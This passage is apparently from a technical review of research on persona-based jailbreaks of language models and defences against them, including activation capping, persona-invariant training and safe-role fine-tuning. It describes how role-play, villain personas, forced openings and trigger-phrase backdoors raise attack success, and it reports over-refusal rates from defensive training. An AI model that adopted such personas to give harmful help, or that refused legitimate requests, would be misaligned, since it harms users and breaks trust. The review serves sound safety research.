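They began with a list of 275 roles, from reviewer and lawyer to ghost and swarm. For each role they wrote five system prompts with the help of a language model, and combined them with 240 questions that different characters would answer differently. This gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge removed the answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for the role. (A role could have two vectors, one from answers that played it fully and one from answers in which the model still called itself an AI.)

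They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The first component is the direction of greatest variation, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles, which is few for vectors with thousands of numbers.

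The first component was nearly the same in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with correlations above 0.92 between each pair of models. Consultants, analysts, reviewers and evaluators were towards one end, and ghosts, bards, hermits and tricksters were towards the other. The models' ordinary answers as the Assistant were almost at the professional extreme. The Assistant was in the middle on the other components. The later components varied more between models and were harder to interpret.

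This suggested a simpler definition. The Assistant Axis is the average activation when the model behaves normally, minus the average of the role vectors:

Assistant Axis = default activation − mean of the role vectors

The axis points from the average character towards the Assistant. An activation's projection, which is its inner product with the axis, measures how Assistant-like the model is at that moment. The axis and the first component point in similar directions, but the researchers recommend the axis for other models because the main variation among roles might not always concern the Assistant.

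To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers added multiples of it to the activations while the models answered. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant made the models much less harmful when they played the characters from Shah's 2023 study. The models usually gave harmless answers rather than refusing. For example, Llama, playing a violent environmental activist, recommended boycotts and complaints to regulators.

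Pushing the models away from the Assistant made them take their roles more literally. Qwen normally still introduced itself as a language model when asked to be an economist or a debugger, so an ordinary professional role may hardly displace the Assistant. With a moderate push, it invented a name, a birthplace or a decade of work experience. A stronger push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose, whatever role they had been given.

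### Experts, villains and distance from the Assistant

Harmful answers are moderately more likely when the model is far from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues gave the model a role and an opening question in the first turn, then a harmful question in the second. They tried 2,750 combinations of role and opening question, each with 440 harmful questions. The correlation between distance from the Assistant and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring those figures shows that distance can account for 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate in a linear model.

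A character's morals may be much of what distance from the Assistant persona doesn't measure. That would explain why the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel at about the same distance. In Lu and colleagues' interpretation, leaving the Assistant persona allows a model to take on harmful traits but doesn't guarantee that it will.

This suggests that villains and experts affect the model differently, though none of these studies tested that inference. A villain such as Evil Confidant probably moves the model far from the Assistant and also gives it harmful traits. An expert is near the Assistant, among the analysts and consultants, where harmful answers were very rare. If the prompt gives that expert a bad motive, the model might take on a harmful purpose while still sounding much as it usually does. An alarm based only on distance from the Assistant would then tend to miss the expert,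 and it would also flag many harmless characters, such as bards.

The safety-relay experiments make this plausible, since models answered harmful requests while playing security professionals, who have ordinary jobs. But those researchers didn't measure the Assistant Axis, and Lu's team didn't measure the harm signal, so it isn't known whether a model in such a role stays near the Assistant.

In one of Lu's case studies, Qwen played a broker who arranges insider trading, a character with knowledge, a business and a motive. Its activations started far from the Assistant, so, contrary to the inference, the activations for an expert with a criminal purpose may not resemble those for an ordinary analyst.

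In the same conversation, questions about the broker's background moved the model further from the Assistant, and requests for explanations moved it back. After enough explanations, its activations returned to the normal range. Qwen had consistently given unethical information until then, but it now refused a question about getting a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

A larger set of simulated conversations showed a similar effect. The content of the user's latest message predicted fairly well where the next answer would fall on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction). Technical questions, editing and practical how-to requests kept models near the Assistant. Requests to write in a particular voice, emotional confessions and pressure on the models to reflect on their own nature moved them away. This could matter a good deal for fictional-expert jailbreaks, because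 the detailed explanation the user wants is also what the Assistant usually gives, so asking for it could move the model back toward the Assistant. It isn't known whether that would bring refusals back in other conversations.

### Activation capping

If harmful answers become more likely as a model moves away from the Assistant, a developer could try to limit how far it moves. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping. At each chosen layer, and for every token, it replaces the activation h as follows:

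h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection, τ is a threshold, and min takes the smaller of two numbers. Despite the name, the method sets a floor: it raises any projection below τ to τ and leaves the others alone. (This holds exactly when v has length 1. A longer v would make the correction too large.)

Take a v of length 1 and a τ of 1.

- If the projection is −3, then −3 − 1 = −4, which is smaller than 0. The formula subtracts −4 times v, which is the same as adding 4v, and the projection rises from −3 to 1.
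- If the projection is 2, then 2 − 1 = 1. The smaller of 1 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes.

Only the part of h along the axis changes, which leaves most of what the activation contains about the subject of the conversation intact. In ordinary chats, all the components of Lu's map of characters together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations.

The researchers tried four thresholds and found that the best was close to the average projection of the model's normal Assistant answers. Capping a single layer had too little effect. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama's 80 (56 to 71).

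With these settings, harmful answers to the character jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. To see what this cost, the researchers used four benchmarks:

- IFEval, 541 problems that test whether a model follows precise instructions
- MMLU Pro, 1,400 questions of general knowledge
- GSM8K, 1,000 school maths problems
- EQ-Bench, 171 problems about emotional intelligence, included because the team suspected that capping might harm softer skills

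Overall performance did not fall, and some settings slightly improved some of the scores.

The 60% reduction is relative, so uncapped success rates of 65.3% to 88.5% would fall to roughly 26% to 35%. That is a large improvement, but the remaining rates are still far above those without a character, which never exceeded 4.5%. The 60% figure may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose the settings based on how well they worked against these jailbreaks and afterwards checked them on individual conversations.

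In those conversations, the capped Qwen still agreed to be the insider-trading broker, but it steered the user towards legal alternatives or declined to help. Capping also helped in conversations without a jailbreak. In one, a distressed user spoke of leaving the world behind. The uncapped Llama, which had drifted from the Assistant over many turns, encouraged the idea, whereas the capped version treated it as a sign of serious distress.

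None of the four benchmarks grades the quality of fiction, so they can't show whether a capped model writes worse villains. Making every character more like a helpful consultant could easily make a novel duller. Capping has one advantage over the edits in the safety-relay study because it leaves activations above the threshold unchanged, while those edits shifted every answer and caused many needless refusals. But the threshold is close to the Assistant's own average, so capping also alters some activations in ordinary answers. The two teams measured side effects differently, so it is hard to say how large the advantage is.

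Only someone who controls the running model can apply the method, and someone who runs an open model can leave it out. Lu and colleagues did not test frontier models or models trained to reason at length before answering. They list using the method in real products as an unsolved problem, and they doubt that a single straight line captures everything about the Assistant.

### Whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism

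Capping activations along one direction relies on the targeted jailbreaks having something in common inside the model. Character jailbreaks may, but earlier work found little evidence that jailbreaks in general do.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, producing 10,800 jailbreak attempts. The methods ranged from well-known role-play prompts to spelling tricks and instructions about how an answer must begin. They tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Most methods had low success rates, with a median between 2% and 26% depending on the model. AIM was the strongest attack on Ministral 8B, at over 90%, and a version of Developer Mode was the strongest on Llama 3.1 8B, at 40%. Both prompts dated from 2023, and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, so some developers had still not trained their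 models against them.

The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. The probes used activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. When the training examples included every attack method, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would have been 50% accurate.

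The probes did much worse on methods they hadn't seen. Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful attacks and tested on each in turn after training on the other nine. Average accuracy was typically below 70%. It often fell below 50%, which means that what the probe had learned from nine attacks was misleading about the tenth. Results were consistently better for Ministral. The researchers describe it as the only model without safety training, which might explain the difference, but one model is too few to tell.

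One study concluded that different attacks exploit different features of a model. It also found that probes able to learn curved boundaries were more useful than linear ones for changing the model's behaviour, which suggests that some of these features don't correspond to a single direction. Methods like the Assistant Axis, which use only one direction, may therefore miss them.

The two sets of results can both be right. The safety-relay study found one pattern under four framings, but all four were variations on a professional at work, and a spelling trick has little in common with them. Kirch and colleagues also point out that there may be a shared feature their probes were too simple to find. Their study doesn't sort its attacks into do-anything personas, evil assistants and experts, so it doesn't show whether those three rely on different features. A useful follow-up would be to train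 a probe on DAN-style prompts and test it on fictional experts. If the probe failed, a defence tuned to DAN-style prompts would probably not protect against fictional experts.

### When training has already supplied the character

In the cases so far, the model starts as the Assistant and a prompt moves it away from that character. The result is very different when further training has already given the model a bad character.

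In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models, which means they trained the finished models further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were answers to innocent, everyday questions about health, careers and car maintenance. The answers consistently showed one of three traits: evil, sycophancy (flattery and agreement) or hallucination (confidently making things up).

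The researchers then tried jailbreak prompts that appealed to the trait, using 100 harmful instructions. They counted an answer as a success only if it gave something a person could act on, such as working code or specific steps. The table shows the success rates before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Evil | Sycophantic | Hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 1% | 0% | 0% |
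| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, before | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, after | 81% | 45% | 81% |

The same prompts went from almost useless to highly effective after the training. Training on answers that flattered the user or made things up also made the models much easier to jailbreak, so harmful intent in the answers can't be the whole reason.

Two findings suggest that the character mattered, even though fine-tuning can weaken refusals in general. First, models fine-tuned on bad advice with no particular character showed almost no malice in their answers but did worse on a general knowledge test, while models with an evil character kept their scores. Second, in the evil version of Qwen, successful jailbreaks strongly activated an internal direction associated with evil behaviour, while direct harmful requests that failed left it near its normal level.

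Su and colleagues interpret character as a hidden variable that training establishes and a prompt can activate. In another experiment, they trained models to show a trait only after a trigger phrase. Without the trigger, these models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests, so they would have passed an ordinary safety test. Attacks that combined the trigger with a matching prompt succeeded 44% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the trait.

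The researchers acknowledge that their internal measurements are correlational. They observed that activation along the evil direction rose in successful jailbreaks, but didn't test whether suppressing it would have prevented those jailbreaks. Pairing each trained trait with prompts written for the other two would show how much the match between trait and prompt matters. The models also didn't receive the further safety training that a commercial model normally would after learning the trait.

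This concerns people who fine-tune models, including those who do it to give a product more personality. A user can't do it to someone else's chatbot by typing. In these tests, a sycophantic character raised the success rate of matching jailbreaks from zero to about half, though such a character may look harmless to the people training it.

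## Training a model to refuse the same request in any role

Activation capping corrects a model while it is running. A developer can also train the model further so that a persona no longer affects whether it refuses. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called Persona-Invariant Alignment.

### What should stay the same

The method starts from a goal that Li and colleagues call the structural separation hypothesis. For every persona and every harmful request, an ideal model would be about as likely to answer safely with the persona as without it:

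P(safe answer | persona, request) ≈ P(safe answer | request)

The persona can still change how the model talks. In one example the researchers give, the trained model refuses a dangerous request but keeps some of the character's way of speaking.

Taken literally, the equation also rules out personas that make a model safer, such as the safety monitor that Hu and colleagues tested. This is a small loss, because the attacker usually chooses the persona and a developer can train the same caution into the model directly.

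A bigger problem is that the equation only works if the request is harmful by itself, and the questions that Shah and colleagues put to their fictional advocates often were not. Persona-Invariant Alignment therefore provides a clear training target when a villain persona is asked how to make a weapon, but not when a bigoted persona is asked about the roles of men and women.

### The loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's behaviour is from what the developer wants. The loss here has three parts, of which only the consistency term is new.

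For each harmful request, training moves the model's answer with a persona (the student) closer to its own answer without one (the teacher). Training treats the teacher as fixed when calculating each adjustment, because otherwise the teacher could also move towards the student, making the model less safe without a persona.

Li and colleagues measure the gap with the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares the probabilities that the teacher T and the student S give to each possible outcome y:

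KL(T ∥ S) = Σ T(y) × ln(T(y) ÷ S(y))

Suppose there are only two outcomes, refusing and complying. Without a persona the model refuses with probability 0.98 and complies with probability 0.02. In character it refuses with probability 0.20 and complies with probability 0.80. The divergence is:

0.98 × ln(0.98 ÷ 0.20) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 1.557 − 0.074 ≈ 1.48 nats

(A nat is the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms.) If training raises the chance of refusing in character to 0.80, the divergence falls to about 0.15. It reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. In the real training, the outcomes are tokens, and the researchers compared only the 100 most likely ones.

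The mathematical argument for this term doesn't quite match it. Li and colleagues start from mutual information, which measures how much the persona affects the answer to a given request, and prove that it can't exceed the average *reverse* divergence, KL(S ∥ T), which swaps the student and teacher. In the example above, the reverse divergence is about 2.63 nats.

They then train on the forward version, because reducing the reverse one can make a model give the same stock refusal every time. The forward version penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher would be likely to write, so it should preserve more of the teacher's range. This is a sensible practical reason, but a small forward divergence doesn't guarantee a small reverse one, so the proof motivates the method but doesn't show that it works.

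Consistency alone can't make a model safe, since a model that always complies is perfectly consistent. The other two parts of the loss deal with this:

- Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one harmful, and makes the safe answer more likely relative to the other. The method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO.
- Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers to harmless requests is there to keep the model useful and stop it from refusing too much.

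The total is a weighted sum:

loss = preference loss + 0.1 × fine-tuning loss + 1 × consistency loss

The training used 100 hostile personas from an automated search. Li and colleagues built 10,000 preference pairs with these personas and took another 10,000 from an existing safety dataset. They also added 15,000 harmless examples and had another model rewrite the answers to a third of them in the voice of a random persona, so that the model being trained wouldn't learn to treat every persona as a sign of harm. Training took about three hours on four consumer graphics cards.

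### Results on unseen personas

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then attacked them with personas not used in training. Some of these personas came from a different set of starting characters, based on personality types. Others came from Zhang and colleagues' older search method, run against a different model. The harmful requests came from seven collections.

The table shows the average ASR with these personas and the average share of harmless requests each model refused. The harmless requests come from five other collections, most of them made up of questions that only look harmful.

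| Training | Qwen, ASR | Llama, ASR | Qwen, harmless requests refused | Llama, harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 30.2% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Preference training only | 44.7% | 15.2% | 6.7% | 16.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning only | 12.2% | 7.5% | 19.7% | 15.8% |
| Full method without the consistency term | 9.9% | 7.2% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| Full method | 5.4% | 5.2% | 9.1% | 17.9% |

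The full method had the lowest ASR on both models, but most of the improvement came from ordinary training. Without the consistency term, Qwen's ASR still fell by about 50 percentage points. Adding the term lowered ASR by another 4.5 points for Qwen and 2.0 for Llama, eliminating nearly half of the attacks that still succeeded on Qwen and more than a quarter of those on Llama. The tables give no margins of error, and Llama's 2.0-point drop could depend on the choice of requests.

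About two-thirds of Llama's gain from the consistency term came from one of the seven collections, the real jailbreak prompts gathered by Shen and colleagues. On these prompts, which the attack combined with a hostile persona, the term cut the attack success rate from 22.4% to 13.3%. On two of the other collections, Llama did slightly better without the term. Shen's prompts were also the hardest for the fully trained Qwen, which still failed on 17.6% of them.

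The training also helped against attacks without an added persona. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the share of attacks that succeeded against Qwen fell from 45.8% to 24.2%. The remaining successes point to a weakness in using the model as its own teacher. If the model already gives a harmful answer without the persona, training it to match that answer doesn't help, and only the preference training can teach it to refuse.

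Li and colleagues describe their method as a contest in which the attacker searches for new personas after each round of training, but they don't report how well a fresh search works against the finished models. The test personas were new to the models, but nobody had selected them for their success against the finished models, as a determined attacker would. An automated judge, WildGuard, both helped to choose the training personas and scored the final answers, so the training may partly have taught the models to avoid what WildGuard labels as harmful.

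### The cost in refused requests

Training against personas raised the share of harmless requests refused from 5.4% to 9.1% for Qwen and from 12.8% to 17.9% for Llama. These rates are equally weighted averages over five collections of requests, four of which consist of requests that are easily mistaken for harmful ones. Refusals should therefore be rarer in everyday use, but novelists, nurses and security staff regularly ask such questions.

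The paper's summary of these results is too favourable. It says that the method consistently avoids the aggressive refusals of plain fine-tuning on Llama, but Llama refused 17.9% of harmless requests with the full method and 15.8% with plain fine-tuning. The full method did worse on four of the five collections. It also lowered Llama's ASR by 2.3 points compared with plain fine-tuning, and whether that justifies the extra refusals depends on what the model is for. On Qwen, the full method had both a lower ASR and fewer needless refusals.

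The consistency term doesn't seem to cause the extra refusals, since both models refused slightly fewer harmless requests with it than without it. One possible reason is that it ties the refusal in character to the one the model would give anyway, which makes the model less likely to learn a general habit of refusing.

Role-playing ability barely changed. On CharacterEval, a Chinese test of how well chatbots play characters, the average scores for consistency, conversation and attractiveness fell by at most 0.06 points, from starting values between 2.7 and 3.6. Because these averages cover many characters, the models could still have become worse at playing villains. Li and colleagues seem to have asked the harmless questions without a persona. If so, the 9.1% and 17.9% don't measure how often a trained model refuses a harmless request in the middle of a story.

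Llama maintained its general ability. Qwen's average over five scores fell from 65.0% to 62.9%. Most of the decline came from lower scores on school science questions, and the rest from slightly worse instruction following. Preference training or plain fine-tuning alone caused nearly the same drop in science, so training against personas probably didn't cause it.

### From small models to larger ones

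Tests on two 2024 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters can't show how the method would work on the models most people use. A larger model can follow a subtler character over a longer conversation, while these tests put a short persona and a question into one message. A larger model may also be better at telling a dangerous request from a harmless one, which could reduce the over-refusal.

Training a model to answer a jailbreak prompt as it would answer the plain request has some support at a larger scale. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They collected harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered inside a jailbreak, and some of these jailbreaks used role-play. They then fine-tuned the model to give its plain refusal to the jailbreak version. On ClearHarm,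 a set of clearly harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

This training also made the model less helpful, and it answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. A variant that matched the model's activations instead of its words still answered 88.3% of them, but it stopped far fewer attacks, with an average attack success rate of 38.1% compared with 5.7%. Irpan and colleagues left out the usual examples that teach a model to answer harmless requests that look harmful, and they expect that adding them would help. They also warn that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe if its answers to the plain requests are bad, so they removed those cases from the training data.

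*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains on similar pairs, giving the teacher the direct request and the student the jailbreak version. It treats role-play as one of several ways to change a request's appearance without changing its intent.

The results don't always carry over, even between similar experiments. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) used answer-matching to train Gemma 3 27B against jailbreaks, and the attack success rate on ClearHarm went from 49% to 51%. When they instead trained the model to stay calm after a user kept rejecting its answers, the rate rose to 87%, apparently because the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure.

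Gautam and colleagues had more success with personas. In a persona attack, the prompt lists harmless biographical facts about a person, and the model gradually starts to answer as that person. They trained Gemma on 200 examples about Hitler, mixed with 200 ordinary instructions, and tested it on 44 figures, including fictional villains and well-liked cultural icons. The trained model adopted none of their identities and still behaved well with the benign figures. A version of the training that matched one kind of internal activity also stopped the model from adopting identities, but it worsened the model's behaviour with benign figures.

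The defence Gemma learned from training on one villain also worked for 43 other people, which is encouraging. Nobody had asked Gemma to play these figures, so ignoring the facts was always the right response. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the trained model would still take a part when a user openly offered one, which is a slight concern for fiction. None of the consistency methods worked when the facts came after the question.

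### Training in a safe role

Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, take nearly the opposite approach to Li's team, which tries to stop personas from affecting safety. They train a safe persona into the model so thoroughly that no prompt has to mention it.

Qwen3-Max, a large model, first wrote a profile of a fictional person who is honest, kind, principled and competent at almost any task. It then answered about 600 questions as this person. The questions came from two personality tests and an international survey of values, because different characters answer such questions differently, whereas most people would give the same answer to an arithmetic problem.

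A model trained only on questionnaires might learn only to fill them in, so the researchers had Qwen3-Max turn the questions into everyday situations. For example, an item about making friends easily became a story about being invited to a neighbour's house. They also added 240 harmful requests that the character declines, giving reasons that fit its values. They then fine-tuned small models on the answers without the profile, so the models had to learn the character from how it spoke.

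For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on ordinary conversations and plain refusals of the same 240 requests, with almost exactly the same amount of text. The table compares the two kinds of training. "Forced opening" means the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, as if the model had already agreed to help. The last two columns show how often the model fully answered harmless questions that look harmful.

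| Model | ASR, untrained | ASR, plain refusals | ASR, safe role | Forced opening, plain refusals | Forced opening, safe role | Harmless answered, plain refusals | Harmless answered, safe role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.6% | 7.7% | 1.8% | 65.1% | 23.3% | 24.4% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 15.3% | 8.7% | 42.6% | 16.5% | 30.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 55.6% | 14.1% | 14.4% | 41.3% | 19.6% | 24.0% | 35.6% |
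| LRC 4B | 37.2% | 22.2% | 18.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% | 49.6% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 24.1% | 20.6% | 21.9% | 17.2% | 28.6% | 26.4% | 42.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B Instruct | 7.5% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% | 56.8% | 66.4% |

The safe role's advantage is clearest against forced openings, where the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. A model that has mainly learned to begin with "I can't" loses much of its protection against these attacks. The safe role more than halved the attack success rate on the first four models. Pang and colleagues conclude that the character continues to guide the answer after its first words.

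Unlike the first four models, the two marked "Instruct" had already received chat training. For them, the safe role gave a higher average ASR than plain refusals. With a forced opening, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct had an ASR of 28.6% with the safe role, compared with 17.2% with plain refusals and 22.5% with no extra training.

The researchers suggest that these models already have a settled character, which the new one has to displace. Results from a personality test fit this explanation. The researchers measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the five possible answers, where zero would mean complete certainty. For Qwen 3 4B Instruct, training raised the figure from 0.20 to 0.91, making its personality less stable. This is a serious limitation, because almost every chatbot has had chat training before anyone tries to jailbreak it.

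Safe-role training also caused a lot of over-refusal, though usually less than training on plain refusals did. The best model fully answered only 66.4% of the harmless questions, and Gemma answered fewer than half. The researchers left the untrained models out of this comparison but say those models already answered most such questions. Qwen3-Max judged the answers and had also written the character and its training data, so its judgements could favour answers in its own style.

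The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, so the study leaves the same doubt about scale as Li's. Training LRC 4B on the character's answers lowered its average ASR from 37.2% to 18.8%, while putting the character's profile in its system prompt lowered it only to 33.0%. Some of that difference may come from the 240 refusals, which were in the training data but not the prompt.

### Two ideas of a persona

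Li and colleagues treat a persona as context that affects how the model expresses itself but should not affect whether it refuses. Pang and colleagues treat refusal as part of a character, so a model refuses because the person it is playing wouldn't help.

Earlier evidence gives each side some support. In the safety-relay experiments, role-play left the harm signal at the request largely intact, which suggests that a model can recognise a harmful request whatever part it is playing. Li's training could work by making better use of that recognition. But Su and colleagues made models much easier to jailbreak by training them on a bad character's answers to innocent questions. Pang's method is close to the reverse of that experiment, and if training on character can weaken safety, it can probably strengthen it too.

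The two ideas lead to different expectations when a user asks the model to play a villain. If the decision to refuse is separate from the role, the model can play the villain well and still decline to explain how to make a poison. If the decision belongs to the safe character, a model that plays the villain convincingly may lose its reasons for refusing. Li and colleagues tested whether their models could still play roles. Pang and colleagues tested jailbreaks from Shen's collection but didn't measure how well their models play other characters. A model with a safe role might refuse to play the villain, play him as a kind and principled person, or play him well and lose the protection.

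## Villains and other legitimate characters in role-playing services

A company that runs a role-playing service can't simply refuse dark characters. Crime novelists need murderers, and a fantasy game needs someone for the player to fight. Villains are an ordinary part of the product, and the company has asked the model to stay in character.

Companion apps such as Character.ai and Replika depend on the same instruction. According to *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of safety in these apps, a role-play companion has to keep one persona, with its goals and beliefs, throughout its conversations. Users can often write the characters themselves, so a service may have far more characters than its staff could check.

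But a jailbreak relies on the same loyalty to the role. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace much of the danger to particular combinations of a villain and a user's question, which they call risk coupling. In their example, the Joker gives bomb-making instructions as part of a game's plot. Their proposed method adjusts the balance between safety and convincing role-play for each combination, so a villain can be less guarded about his childhood than about explosives.

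### How well models play villains

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how faithfully language models play characters of different moral quality. They took scenes from an existing collection of fiction and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each character on a four-level moral scale, from level 1 (such as Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables*) to level 4 (such as the cruel boy-king Joffrey Baratheon). Only 2.6% of the characters in the full collection were villains, so they built a test set of 800 characters, with 200 from each level.

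They then told models to play a given character and continue a scene. The test covered 18 model configurations, including versions of Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen, some tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the average scores.

| Level | Kind of character | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragon, who is virtuous and selfless | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good, who means well but may use questionable methods | 3.14 |
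| 3 | Egoist, who puts their own interests first | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villain, who sets out to harm others or cause chaos | 2.62 |

To produce these scores, a language model looked for places where the performance didn't fit the character and rated each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The formula was:

score = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × M + 0.15 × T

D is the sum of the ratings, M is the worst single rating and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the extra chances to lapse in a longer scene. A character who speaks six times and has two lapses, rated 3 and 1, scores 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.6.

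Most of the decline came between levels 2 and 3, where the average score fell by 0.43. It fell by only 0.09 between level 3 (egoists) and level 4 (villains). Models therefore start to struggle when a character becomes selfish, well before the character wants to hurt anyone. Changing the instruction from "you are" to "you are playing" the character made little difference. Reasoning didn't help either. In the seven models that could run with or without it, the average villain score was 2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without.

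Lapses by characters with negative traits had an average severity penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. Among the negative traits that villains typically have, "hypocritical" (3.55), "deceitful" (3.54) and "selfish" (3.52) had the highest penalties.

In one scene, two ancient schemers meet outside a tower, and one wants to talk her way in. GLM-4.6, which had the best villain score (2.96), wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats, which made the characters unpleasant but not cunning.

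Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness and so may make deceit harder to portray. This is plausible, but their own figures don't fully support it. "Loyal" had a higher penalty than any other common trait at every level of the scale, reaching 3.74 among villains, and nobody trains models to avoid loyalty. The penalty for cruelty in villains (3.33) was about the same as the penalty for kindness in flawed but good characters (3.31).

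The comparison between models is also mixed. The researchers point out that Claude models did much worse on villains than on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Yet the two lowest villain scores belonged to Qwen3-Max (2.33) and DeepSeek V3 (2.41). Grok 4 had one of the largest drops between levels 2 and 3, and a later Grok model was among those that almost never refused to write a fallacy in Kanke's test. A direct test would compare the same model before and after safety training, and would need human readers because the automated judge may also have trouble recognising a good liar.

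Whatever their cause, these results suggest that defences that hold a model close to its Assistant persona, such as activation capping, could make it worse at playing villains. The Assistant is honest and considerate, so keeping a model close to it would probably weaken the traits that models already portray worst. Testing capped models on these 800 characters would be a good way to measure this effect.

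Much of that loss would also do nothing for safety. A villain who lies convincingly to another character puts nobody in danger, but even a badly acted one can explain how to make a weapon. A service needs to restrict such explanations while still letting villains lie convincingly within the story.

### How far a persona changes moral judgements

A character's moral views should differ from the Assistant's, since playing the character would otherwise have little point. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) measures how much a persona changes a model's moral views and how steadily the model keeps to the new ones.

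They used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard instrument in moral psychology. It has 30 questions about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each answered on a scale from 0 to 5. Fifteen models answered every question ten times as each of 100 personas, for 30,000 answers per model. The researchers calculated two measures from the standard deviations of these answers:

robustness = 1 ÷ average standard deviation of one persona's repeated answers to the same question

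susceptibility = average, over the questions, of the standard deviation between different personas' mean answers

Suppose a model plays a nurse and a mercenary and answers a single question about compassion. The nurse's average answer is 5 and the mercenary's is 1. Both are 2 points from the overall mean of 3, so the susceptibility is 2. If each character's repeated answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, the robustness is 10. A robust model therefore plays each character consistently, but its morals can still change completely between characters.

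| Model | Robustness | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.70 | 0.751 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.73 | 0.809 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.48 | 0.821 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.86 | 0.663 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.96 | 1.043 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.59 | 0.667 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.33 | 0.915 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.27 | 0.698 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 33 times as robust as DeepSeek V3, a ratio that looks large partly because the measure is a reciprocal. On the questionnaire's scale, the typical variation in a persona's answers was about 0.01 points for Claude and 0.31 for DeepSeek. Changing the persona had a larger effect in every model, from about 0.7 points in GPT-4o Mini and Llama 4 Scout to 1.0 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some personas changed the answers much more, and under one of them the average rating across models for questions about harm fell from 4.11 to 2.91.

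The two measures were almost unrelated across the 15 models, with a correlation of −0.03. Claude's susceptibility was near the middle of the range, so its steadiness didn't come from ignoring the persona. Steadiness doesn't guarantee a good performance, since the same Claude model ranked tenth of 18 at playing villains in the study by Yi's team.

Costa and colleagues suggest that robustness comes mainly from post-training and susceptibility from pretraining. They base this on finding that the company behind a model accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), while its link with susceptibility wasn't statistically significant. But the company accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, and 15 models from six companies are too few to rule out a real effect. The study also didn't compare models before and after post-training.

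Susceptibility is mostly a good thing for a role-playing service, since a mercenary who rates compassion as irrelevant is in character. But the questionnaire measures what a character believes, so it can't show whether the model becomes more willing to give dangerous help, such as explaining how to build a bomb. It may also miss the most extreme characters, because the researchers excluded any persona for which a model refused to give a rating even after repeated attempts.

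### Declining a request in character

A stock refusal in the middle of a story is safe but breaks the fiction. *Stay in Character, Stay Safe* (Liao, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents DASE, a system designed to avoid this without retraining the model. It adds text to the prompt, so a service can use it with a closed model accessed over the internet.

The system prepares this text in advance. An automated attacker writes requests designed to make a character say something harmful or act out of character, and a judge checks the answers for both faults. When an answer fails, a language model works out why and updates three collections:

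- general rules about what every character must refuse
- rules for one character, such as how a particular villain would turn a request down
- examples of safe answers in that character's voice, which the system makes by rewriting failed answers until the judge accepts them

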